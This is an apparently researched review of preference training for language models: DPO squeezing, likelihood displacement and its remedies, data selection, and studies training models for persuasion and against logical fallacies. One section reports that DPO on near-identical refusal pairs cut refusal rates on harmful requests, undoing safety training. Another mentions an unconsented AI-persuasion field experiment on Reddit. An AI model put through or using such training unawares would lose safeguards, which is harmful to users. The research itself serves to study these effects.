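The four-word example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen text. If "strengthen" were the chosen word at the same position, with an equal push, the side effects on the other logits would cancel and "strengthen" would rise from 9% to 21%. But two responses usually diverge after a few words. From then on, the model is predicting from different contexts, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are different enough.

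### Chosen and rejected texts that are too similar

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that DPO can make a chosen response less likely even when it is a single token. By the reasoning above, this shouldn't happen, because the two responses share the same context. They gave models a statement and asked for a one-word reply on whether they agreed. After a pass of SFT on the chosen words, they ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated the test with ten different prompts and averaged the largest falls in the chosen word's probability.

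When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" became more likely. Razin and colleagues call this drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. They consider it benign when the probability shifts to equally good responses, as in the Llama example, and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones.

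DPO can make good text less likely because of how a model represents words. Each token has a vector of numbers, and the model scores the token by how well this vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a simplified example, the first number in each vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−2, 0), "Never" at (−3, 1) and "Yes" at (2, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the state moves in the direction (1, −1), which is towards agreement and therefore towards "Yes". Training also raises the score of "No" directly, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The four-word example did not show this because it kept the internal state fixed.

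For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H be the sum of the internal state vectors that the model computes at each position of a response. Then

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score is high when the two sums point in similar directions and the rejected text's sum is large. Razin and colleagues sorted two preference datasets by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the groups with low scores and fell further as the score increased. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, proposed earlier as a possible cause, did not predict the fall.

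High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. The length correction described in the previous section gives extra weight to pairs whose chosen text is shorter. A developer who uses it to stop a model from becoming long-winded may therefore be favouring the pairs most prone to displacement, although nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

The groups with low scores also count against the view that the fall is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument for that view based on the KL divergence. If the chosen texts are typical samples from the reference model, then the average drop in their log-probability is

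$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \ge 0$$

so any change to the model makes them less likely on average. This may account for part of the fall after SFT on the chosen texts, which makes the reference model write similar ones. But chosen texts are a selection of the better responses, and a model can raise the probability of that selection while lowering the probability of its typical output.

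### How displacement undid safety training

Razin and colleagues then tested the practical consequences by training two chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Researchers often recommend on-policy pairs like these.

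DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out of training. Both models refused most requests before DPO, so for over 70% of the requests the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of refusals in general.

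The equivalent in persuasive writing would be two essays by one model that argue the same side with the same structure and differ only in a few phrases. DPO could then make that whole approach less likely, including its strengths. Essays are harder to sort into right and wrong than refusals, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to say where the lost probability goes. They also note that preference training often improves chatbots' general performance, which suggests that displacement is often harmless.

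### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen text to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

A larger λ increases the penalty when the chosen text loses probability. The added term favours the outcome in which the chosen text is more likely when two outcomes have the same gap. Liu and colleagues describe a similar combination in an earlier method, SLiC-HF, which ranks two responses by their probabilities and adds an SFT term on either a human-approved response or the best of the model's own.

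In the refusal experiment, adding the SFT term kept refusals from falling. Refusals rose more than they did with the SFT term when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again. DPO also worked well, without displacement, on a separate set of human-labelled pairs from a variety of models.

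DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, is more selective because it adds a penalty only when the chosen text's probability drops below its level in the reference model. The model can still make the rejected text less likely, but it is penalized if it widens the gap by letting the chosen text's probability fall below that level too. Razin and colleagues tested adding an SFT term rather than this penalty, so their results don't show whether DPO-Positive does better.

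Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses likely, so DPO lowers the probability of likely responses instead of ones that are already rare. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters this way, and two AI judges compared its answers to 1,000 test questions with those of a model that had the usual SFT on chosen responses only.

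| Passes of DPO | Win rate of SFT on both, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate of SFT on both, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on the worse responses made the model's output slightly worse before DPO, as one would expect, but better after DPO. The size of the improvement varied considerably between judges, and after two passes Claude's judgments showed almost no difference. The comparison left out responses that had degenerated into repetition. Ren and Sutherland report that these were less common with the new method, so the win rates may understate its benefit.

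Ordinary DPO was still useful despite squeezing. After four passes, the model with the usual SFT stage beat its SFT-only version in 67.3% of GPT-3.5's comparisons and 64.1% of Claude's. Output can therefore improve, at least for a while, even as good responses become less probable. In the version with SFT on both responses, both judges preferred the model after four passes to the same model after six, which suggests that training should stop fairly early.

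Other remedies change the size or direction of the training step. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* softens the downward push on the rejected text. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss is sharply curved, where the downward push grows fastest. It uses an optimisation method that limits movement in those directions.

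### Which pairs are worth training on

If an unlikely rejected text causes squeezing, responses sampled from the model itself should make better training pairs. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods by whether they sample new responses during training and whether they lower the probability of bad responses, using small artificial problems and two standard preference datasets. Each feature generally improved on SFT with the chosen responses, and combining them helped further.

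The benefit depended on how likely the best responses were under the reference model. SFT on a fixed dataset could be enough if they were already likely, but it moved probability towards them too slowly if they were not. SFT trains the model to give some probability to every good example, whereas reinforcement learning and some contrastive methods can concentrate probability on a few. For example, if the chosen speeches include calm, statistical ones and passionate, personal ones, SFT trains the model to produce both styles. With the other methods, the model may settle on one style and improve faster, but its speeches would be less varied.

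The refusal experiment shows that on-policy sampling isn't sufficient. The rejected text is then already likely under the model, which reduces squeezing, but two responses from one model may be so similar that DPO lowers the probability of what they have in common. A useful pair therefore needs a rejected text that the model could plausibly have written and a clear difference between the chosen and rejected texts. Sampling many responses and pairing a strong one with a weak one is a natural way to get both.

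Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put more emphasis on the chosen text. DPO's results changed little when they varied the quality of the rejected responses and kept the chosen ones fixed, but improved consistently when they improved the chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed. Improving the chosen responses also helped when the quality gap between the two stayed the same. They conclude that widening the gap helps mainly because it tends to bring in higher-quality chosen responses.

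This doesn't mean that a model can do without rejected texts. In the first DPO paper, extra SFT on the chosen summaries alone brought no significant gain. Pan and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were, which is a different test from removing them, and their own theory makes the rejected texts essential. If the chosen and rejected texts for a prompt come independently from the distributions π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

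$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The model raises the probability of texts that are more common among the chosen texts than among the rejected ones, and lowers it for texts that are less common. If the chosen and rejected texts have the same distribution, the ratio of their probabilities is always 1 and the model learns nothing. Two sets of rejected texts that differ only where good texts never occur give nearly the same result, so making bad essays even worse in ways that no good essay resembles teaches the model little.

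The formula also shows when DPO amounts to SFT. If the rejected texts come from the reference model and beta is 1, π_l and π_ref cancel, leaving π_w, the distribution that SFT on the chosen texts aims for. Pan and colleagues find a similar equivalence for a version of DPO in which good chosen responses stay fixed while the current model keeps generating new rejected ones.

Developers normally use smaller values of beta, which can give very different results. Suppose 60% of chosen essays open with a question, compared with 40% of rejected essays and 40% of the reference model's essays. At a beta of 1, the best model would open 60% of its essays with a question, just as SFT would. At 0.5 the figure would be 77%, and at 0.1 it would be over 99.9%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation helps explain the runaway headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

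In that experiment, Geng and colleagues got a slight improvement from examples worse than the model's own writing, although Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better than its chosen examples. A small beta makes this improvement possible. Good chosen texts are still safer, because they help even when the difference between chosen and rejected texts is a poor guide to quality.

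Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if it never appears in the data, but their theorem holds only if a model can adjust each response separately. Ren and Sutherland's curves show that real models can't, since the probabilities of paraphrases that never appeared in training changed along with those of the originals. The practical advice is still sensible, because if training changes a good response's probability only by accident, the change may well be in the wrong direction.

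### Coherence and fluency after emotional training

None of these experiments scored coherence and fluency separately. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) did so in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to express emotions such as anger and joy. They controlled the strength of the effect by changing the number of training steps, and used GPT-4o to identify the emotion in open-ended answers and assess text quality. The table gives their representative result for each training method and for a prompt that included examples of the emotion and asked the model to express it intensely.

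| | Training steps | Answers with the intended emotion | Fluency (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | not applicable | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| SFT | 2,048 | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 128 | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Prompt with examples | none | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |

DPO reduced text quality more than SFT did, even though it used a sixteenth as many training steps, and it was less successful at conveying the emotion. The two methods also used different data. SFT trained on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, while DPO trained on user-written texts that people had labelled by emotion. The model did not write those texts, so they are off-policy, and squeezing could have contributed to the damage. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not measure probabilities, and the choice of data alone could explain the difference.

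Banayeeanzade and colleagues warn that SFT can also make a model incoherent if the learning rate is too high, and they treated an average fluency score below 4 as a failure of the method. They did not expect perfect prose from a model expressing strong emotion, since people also write less clearly when upset. But with both SFT and DPO, coherence fell about twice as far as fluency, so a developer who checks only whether the sentences read naturally could miss most of the loss.

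## Arguments from an online forum

In *SAD*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used discussions from the forum ChangeMyView to train language models to argue. An AI judge scored the models trained with DPO well above those trained with SFT, and Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO has clear advantages for debate and persuasive writing. But their scores for the same models before any of this training make that conclusion much less secure.

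### From forum threads to preference pairs

Liu and colleagues collected 26,726 discussions from 2016 to 2020 and followed each chain of replies down from the original post. After filtering out very short posts, they had 392,822 dialogues on 20,619 topics. The dialogues averaged 3.7 turns, with about 120 tokens per turn. Paid workers marked whether each turn supported or opposed the topic and which of five strategies it used: asking a question, explaining a cause, giving an example, drawing an analogy, or stating a view. Three examiners later checked the labels on 200 arguments, and all three agreed with 86.5% of them.

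The models had to write the next reply in a dialogue. The prompt had two versions, only one of which named the strategies to use. Neither had a field for the side the model should take, although Liu and colleagues include a side in their definition of the task.

The preference pairs come from places where one comment had several direct replies. Each topic apparently supplied one pair, the two replies with the largest difference in votes, with the more popular reply labelled as chosen. That would give at most 20,619 pairs. The two replies did not have to argue for the same side, so the votes may reflect which opinion the voters shared rather than which reply was better argued.

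Liu and colleagues give no settings for SFT and do not mention selecting its training replies by votes, so the SFT models presumably learned from popular and unpopular comments alike. They also don't say whether DPO started from the SFT models. In their settings for the debating models, they list DPO as the training stage, with a beta of 0.1 and three passes through the data, and list no earlier stage.

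### Scores before and after training

GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The table gives its scores for the prompt without strategies.

| | Relevance | Coherence | Persuasiveness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 3.00 | 3.38 | 2.79 | 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 3.08 | 2.90 | 2.30 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 3.41 | 3.62 | 2.77 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 4.14 | 4.09 | 3.85 | 4.27 |
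| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.04 | 3.97 |
| Qwen3 8B, DPO | 4.17 | 4.29 | 3.88 | 4.37 |

The judge rated DPO above SFT on persuasiveness by 0.47 points for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. Almost all of this gap arose because SFT lowered the untuned models' scores, by 0.49 and 0.81 points. The judge rated the DPO models about as persuasive as the untuned ones. On coherence, DPO scored 0.72 points above SFT for Llama and 0.73 for Qwen. SFT had lowered the untuned models' coherence scores by 0.48 and 0.53 points, while DPO raised them by between 0.2 and 0.25 points.

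Naming the strategies in the prompt changed the persuasiveness scores only slightly. The main exception was Qwen, whose score fell to 3.72 for the untuned version and rose to 3.97 for the DPO version, so DPO may have made it better at using a strategy when told to. The SFT models' scores hardly changed.

The untuned scores come from a separate table, so the comparison is fair only if the models and prompts match. The model names are the same, and Liu and colleagues describe one pair of prompt templates and one GPT-4.1 judge for the whole study. But they don't state whether "Llama3.1-8B" is the base model or the version Meta trained to follow instructions, so they could have tested one and trained the other.

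Some of the untuned scores are also odd. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 3.12 on persuasiveness, well above the 8B model. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 2.40 without strategies and 3.90 with them, while the 1B version scored about 3.7 both times. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error, and with jumps this large, a difference of a few hundredths of a point is not meaningful. The fall after SFT is more believable because it appears in both models on coherence, persuasiveness and fluency.

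The DPO models scored within 0.03 points of the untuned models on persuasiveness. If DPO had started from the SFT models, it would have had to undo SFT's damage almost exactly in both cases. It seems likelier that DPO started from the untuned models and didn't change their writing much. If so, the study compares DPO alone with SFT alone, which is unusual.

This would also fit the squeezing effect. People wrote both texts in each pair, so a chatbot would have been unlikely to produce either, and DPO on unlikely texts tends to reinforce the outputs that were already most likely. A model could therefore go through DPO on forum comments and still sound like a chatbot. This is only a guess, since Liu and colleagues did not track the probabilities.

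### What human raters preferred

Five graduate students with debating experience rated the untuned and DPO models, but not the SFT models, on 100 test examples, using a three-point scale. Liu and colleagues trained a third judge, a version of Qwen3 8B that predicts the number of likes a comment would get, scaled to between 0 and 1. Here are all three sets of persuasiveness scores, again without strategies in the prompt.

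| | GPT-4.1 (1 to 5) | Human raters (1 to 3) | Likes evaluator (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 2.79 | 1.33 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 2.30 | not rated | 0.651 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 2.77 | 1.77 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 3.85 | 1.46 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 3.04 | not rated | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 8B, DPO | 3.88 | 1.83 | 0.671 |

DPO clearly improved the human raters' scores but not GPT-4.1's. The human raters scored Llama 0.44 points higher for persuasiveness with DPO and Qwen 0.37 points higher, about a fifth of the scale's range, and found both DPO models more coherent and fluent. They rated the DPO version of Llama well above untuned Qwen, whereas GPT-4.1 scored it more than a point lower.

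It is unclear whether GPT-4.1 missed a real improvement or the raters liked something other than better arguments, such as a less robotic tone. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the raters agreed with one another or whether they knew which model had written each reply. Still, the arguments are meant to persuade people, and these are the study's only human ratings of the models' arguments, so they should count for more than GPT-4.1's scores. They are a good reason to think that DPO did something useful.

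But they can't show that SFT did harm. If the raters preferred DPO's replies because they sounded more like a person on a forum, the raters might also have preferred SFT's replies to those of the untuned models.

The likes evaluator and the human raters both ranked the two DPO models above the two untuned ones. The evaluator scored SFT above the untuned model for Llama but below it for Qwen, so even the finding that SFT made the models less persuasive depends partly on the judge. However, the evaluator is not an independent check on DPO, because votes also determined which comment in each preference pair was chosen.

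### What likes measure

Liu and colleagues validated the evaluator by comparing its predictions with real vote counts, and found a correlation of 0.71. They describe this as strong alignment with human judgment, but whether the evaluator measures persuasiveness depends on why people vote.

On ChangeMyView, the person who posted an opinion can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, while any reader can vote. Wei, Liu and Li (2016), in *Is This Post Persuasive?*, studied 374,472 comments from the forum's longer threads and found that 42% had no votes beyond the author's automatic one. Earlier comments and comments by well-known users had higher scores. Among the first ten comments in a thread, posting order alone predicted the top comment better than surface features of the text, such as length. Order scored 0.46 and the text features 0.37, on a measure where a random prediction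 scores 0.26 and a perfect one scores 1.

Votes carry some information about persuasion. In the same data, 78.7% of the comments that won a delta scored above the median for their thread. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) found that arguments about causes and examples won the most deltas, and that comments questioning the relevance of someone's point were 42% less likely to win one. Votes showed similar but weaker patterns.

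The timing problem is fairly easy to reduce. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which includes about 41,600 pairs of comments from ChangeMyView, a comment counts as preferred only if it got more votes than the other despite being posted later. Liu and colleagues describe no such correction. Choosing the pair with the largest difference in votes could make the problem worse, because a large difference is to be expected when one reply came early and the other came after most readers had left.

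Timing might also explain part of the evaluator's 0.71. The evaluator's input includes the debate so far, which shows how far down the thread a comment is, and a comment near the top usually has more readers than one ten replies down. The evaluator could therefore predict votes quite well without measuring the argument's quality. A better test would be whether it can rank replies to the same comment.

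Voters can also influence each other, because Reddit shows the scores. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a randomised experiment in which a single random downvote significantly lowered a comment's average score, while a single random upvote had no significant effect. An early downvote could therefore cause a good argument to be labelled as the rejected text.

### Why imitating forum comments can make a model worse

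If GPT-4.1's assessment of SFT is correct, the obvious explanation is that the models already argued better than the people whose comments they were trained on. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports a test in which human evaluators rated the persuasiveness of ChangeMyView replies. A random reply by GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini had roughly an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a random human reply, although OpenAI had picked persuasive human replies. Those models are stronger than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so the gap would be smaller for Llama. But the SFT models were apparently trained on ordinary comments rather than the best ones, and Geng and colleagues have shown how much SFT on weaker writing can harm a model.

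Fine-tuning a model on better comments may not be enough to make it more persuasive. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the forum. One group of replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. These replies won a delta 9% of the time (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%), compared with 17% (12% to 23%) for models without this fine-tuning and 3% for human commenters. The fine-tuned model still won deltas about three times as often as human commenters, but the fine-tuning seems to have made it less persuasive.

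This evidence is unusually direct because the people being persuaded made the judgment. It isn't a clean test of SFT, though. In both groups, an AI judge chose the best of 16 drafts for each post, and the other group's drafts came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which may have given the judge better drafts to choose from. The experiment also drew heavy criticism because the forum's users had not consented to it, and the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

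Another possibility is that the forum comments were too unlike the models' own writing. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) found that SFT worked better on responses close to what a model would write itself than on responses from the strongest model available. If so, fine-tuning on even excellent forum comments could make a model worse. Fine-tuning on the model's own best arguments would avoid the mismatch, but nobody did this in either ChangeMyView study.

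A third experiment suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which human texts are safe to train on. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama 3 8B Instruct on tweets, then instruction-tuned it. Its score on science questions fell from 77.2 to 72.1 after training on long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, and to 57.2 after training on short, popular ones. However, the questions tested reasoning rather than writing, and tweets are much worse training material than ChangeMyView comments.

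Part of SFT's apparent damage could also come from the judge. The forum's comments average 120 tokens, so a model that learns to imitate them will write short, informal replies. Chatbots tend to write organised essays, which AI judges tend to score higher. In one published example, a person asks what it would mean to "standardize" elections, while GPT-4.1-nano gives a long answer with headings and numbered points. Liu and colleagues don't report the length of the trained models' replies, so we can't tell how much of the fall in GPT-4.1's scores is due to length.

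### Whether DPO has clear advantages

For someone who has only this dataset, DPO is probably a better choice than SFT, since both automatic judges scored it higher for both models. But GPT-4.1 rated the models without fine-tuning as highly as DPO for persuasiveness. The evidence that DPO is better than no fine-tuning comes mainly from five people's ratings of 100 examples.

The study also doesn't show that models learn persuasion better from comparisons than from imitation. DPO training used the votes and SFT apparently didn't, so the SFT model was learning to imitate the same comments that the DPO model was learning to avoid. A fairer test, like the one in the first DPO paper, would include an SFT model trained only on the higher-voted comment in each pair and have the same human raters score it alongside the DPO and untuned models.

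## Short arguments and logical fallacies

Forum votes are an unreliable sign of which argument is better. *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul et al., 2025) instead uses preference pairs in which every rejected argument contains a deliberate fallacy, an error of reasoning that undermines the argument. For example, someone who credits their daily vitamins for never having had the flu commits the fallacy of false causality. DPO on these pairs hardly reduced fallacies in the models' arguments, although one of the two models won far more comparisons after DPO than before.

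### Pairs with a known flaw

The good arguments came from ExplaGraphs, a dataset that pairs each topic with a stance and a short argument, typically 5 to 20 words long. Mouchel and colleagues first ran SFT on 1,968 of these arguments, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two open models from 2023. They then had ChatGPT write four fallacious counterparts to each argument, which gave 7,872 pairs.

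For the topic "Urbanization is terrible for the planet", the chosen argument in one pair is "Urbanization increases pollution." In the rejected argument, ChatGPT wrote that we must either keep urbanizing and destroy the planet or stop and hold back the economy. This is a false dilemma, since cities could also grow in ways that pollute less.

SFT had already used all the chosen arguments, so DPO added no new examples of good writing. This study is therefore a cleaner test of what rejected texts contribute than the ChangeMyView study. But the rejected texts were a poor match for the models' own mistakes. ChatGPT wrote them, so they were off-policy, and a small classifier learned to tell them from the chosen arguments with over 95% accuracy. About 45% of the pairs contained types of fallacy, such as personal attacks, that the SFT version of Llama never produced in its 400 test arguments. Most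 of that model's fallacies were faulty generalizations, which made up only 18% of the pairs.

### More wins, about as many fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues also trained the SFT models with three alternatives to DPO: PPO, with the fallacy classifier as its reward model; KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs; and CPO, which includes an SFT term and doesn't use a reference model. GPT-4 then compared each model's arguments with the SFT model's and, separately, checked every argument for fallacies.

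| | Llama 2: wins and losses against SFT | Llama 2: arguments with a fallacy | Mistral: wins and losses against SFT | Mistral: arguments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | | 34.5% | | 32.5% |
| DPO | 61% to 35% | 31% | 48% to 49% | 33.75% |
| PPO | 49% to 38% | 26% | 49% to 48% | 29% |
| KTO | 46% to 40.5% | 27.75% | 51.5% to 44.5% | 27.75% |
| CPO | 52.5% to 43.5% | 28% | 51.5% to 46.75% | 30% |

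For Llama, DPO won by far the most comparisons but reduced fallacies the least. The share of fallacious arguments fell from 34.5% to 31%, which is 14 fewer arguments across 400 test topics and could be chance. For Mistral, DPO did not improve either measure.

Human raters also liked the DPO model's arguments. Paid workers compared a sample of 200 arguments from the trained versions of Llama with the SFT model's, and three workers judged each comparison. The DPO model won 46.5% of the time, and the published chart appears to show that it tied 39.5% of the time and lost 14%.

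SFT seems to have improved the reasoning more than DPO did. In a pilot on 100 topics, GPT-4 found fallacies in 55% of the arguments by Llama without this fine-tuning, and more than half of these were circular, giving the claim itself as the reason. After SFT, 1% of arguments on the main test were circular. The comparison is rough because the two sets of topics may differ in difficulty. Still, imitating short human arguments apparently helped, whereas imitating forum comments seemed to do harm.

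### How a flawed argument wins

If GPT-4 always chose the sound argument when only one of the two was sound, and otherwise chose each side equally often, DPO's lead over SFT would equal the difference in their fallacy rates. For Llama, that difference was 3.5 points but the actual lead was 26, so nearly all of the lead must have come from something other than fewer fallacies.

Mouchel and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which argument was better for the topic and stance, and they told human raters to pick the one that addressed the topic and stance most clearly. An argument can do that and still be badly reasoned. For example, two of the fallacies in their paper support the claim that AI is bad for the job market. One is circular, and the other is "AI will leave millions of families struggling and unemployed." Most readers would probably choose the second because it at least describes a consequence,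 so a model that switched from the first to the second could be preferred more often without producing fewer fallacies.

GPT-4's preferences may also depend on the order of the arguments. The published prompt puts the SFT argument first, and Mouchel and colleagues don't mention repeating the comparisons with the order reversed. A bias towards either position could easily decide a result as close as Mistral's 48% to 49%.

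Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, found a similar gap between preference and logic without training any models. They staged 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine AI systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Software tracked each side's commitments, and a debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. Readers then made 9,702 judgments comparing excerpts, and ranked all nine AI systems above every student. When ranked by debates won, the AI systems dropped substantially and the students were competitive with them. However, a debater who gives in too readily loses under these rules, so this ranking measures stubbornness as well as logic.

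### Training a model to name the fallacy

Mouchel and colleagues suspected that preference training failed to remove common fallacies because it treats all rejected arguments alike. Their remedy, fallacy-informed preference optimization (FIPO), adds a classification task to CPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} - \lambda \big[ w_0 \log P(\text{no fallacy} \mid y_w) + w_k \log P(k \mid y_l) \big]$$

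This loss is CPO's loss plus a classification penalty. A small classifier attached to the language model uses the model's internal state at the end of each argument to predict which type of fallacy, if any, the argument contains. The penalty grows when the classifier gives a low probability to "no fallacy" for the chosen argument, or to the correct type of fallacy, k, for the rejected one.

The weight w_k is the share of the pairs with that type of fallacy, so mistakes about common types get a larger penalty. If the classifier gives the correct type a probability of 0.5, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.125 for a faulty generalization, which has a weight of 0.18, and 0.014 for equivocation (using a word in two senses), which has a weight of 0.02. Chosen arguments get the lowest weight of any type. Mouchel and colleagues set λ to 0.3 after finding that a higher value reduced fallacies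 further but made the arguments worse in GPT-4's comparisons.

FIPO cut the share of arguments with a fallacy to 17% for Llama and 19.5% for Mistral. In GPT-4's comparisons, it also beat SFT by 63.5% to 33% for Llama and by 68% to 27% for Mistral. For Llama, the whole drop in fallacies came from faulty generalizations, which fell from 27.5% of arguments to 7%. All other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%.

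It isn't obvious why the added term works, because it trains the model to recognise fallacies and doesn't directly train it to avoid writing them. Any effect on writing comes through the parameters the two tasks share. Without the frequency weights, the fallacy rate was 29%, about the same as for plain CPO. Mouchel and colleagues take this as support for weighting by frequency, but removing the weights also makes the classification penalty several times larger unless λ is reduced to compensate, so the penalty's strength may matter as much as its balance. In another test, they used equal numbers of each fallacy, and the rate rose to 37.5%. That dataset had only a third as many pairs, which could account for some of the rise.

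The human ratings don't support Mouchel and colleagues' conclusion that FIPO writes better arguments than DPO. Raters compared each method only with SFT. FIPO won 46% of its comparisons, lost 23% and tied 31%, and its win rate was no higher than DPO's.

A good prompt may reduce fallacies about as much as FIPO does. In the pilot, Mouchel and colleagues defined logical fallacies for the models, gave two examples and told them not to write any. Without any training, the fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21% for Llama and from 38% to 18% for Mistral. These figures come from the 100 pilot topics, so we can't tell from them whether the prompt or FIPO works better, but both prompted rates are well below DPO's.

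### New topics and appeals to emotion

Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the training carried over by giving the Llama models 100 topics from Debatepedia, an online collection of debates. GPT-4 again compared each model with SFT and looked for fallacies.

| | Wins against SFT | Any fallacy | Faulty generalization | Appeal to emotion | Irrelevant argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | | 58% | 17% | 7% | 12% |
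| DPO | 59% | 61% | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| PPO | 54% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 6% |
| KTO | 55% | 44% | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| CPO | 43% | 63% | 24% | 13% | 10% |
| FIPO | 62% | 45% | 18% | 12% | 0% |

Every model produced far more fallacies than it had on the original topics. DPO still won more than half of the comparisons, but its small advantage in reasoning had disappeared. With only 100 topics, the difference between 61% and 58% is too small to distinguish from chance, and a win rate of 59% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

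On unfamiliar subjects, FIPO kept most of its advantage, with fallacies in 45% of its arguments against 58% for SFT. The gain came mainly from irrelevant arguments, which disappeared. Faulty generalizations, which FIPO had almost eliminated before, were as common as in the SFT model's arguments, so whatever it had learned about avoiding them didn't carry over to these subjects. KTO did as well as FIPO on fallacies without any information about their types.

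Appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 16% under DPO, although the training was meant to reduce them, since they made up about 7% of the rejected arguments. The rise is probably not an accident of one training run, because PPO, CPO and FIPO show a similar one. Still, appeal to emotion is only one of several fallacy types that could have changed by chance.

Emotional wording could help a weak argument win by making its weakness harder to see. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotional language to fallacious arguments while keeping the reasoning the same. Readers' scores for identifying the fallacies fell by 14.5% in relative terms. Readers also rated arguments in which they noticed no fallacy as much more convincing than the rest. However, the emotional versions were only slightly more convincing overall, so this effect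 probably explains at most a small part of DPO's wins.

Chen and colleagues also object to counting every appeal to emotion as a fallacy, because an emotion can be justified. If a house is on fire, an argument for leaving it can reasonably make people afraid. Some of the extra emotional appeals that GPT-4 found in DPO's arguments may therefore have been legitimate.

### How reliable the fallacy counts are

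All these fallacy rates depend on GPT-4's ability to spot bad reasoning. Mouchel and colleagues showed its verdicts to paid workers, and a majority agreed with 95.5% of them. But people easily agree with a verdict they have already been shown. When three workers classified each of 200 arguments themselves, at least two chose the same label for only 47% of them. Mouchel and colleagues also classified 200 arguments and found that GPT-4 often labelled false causality as faulty generalization, so the counts for individual fallacy types are less reliable than the totals.

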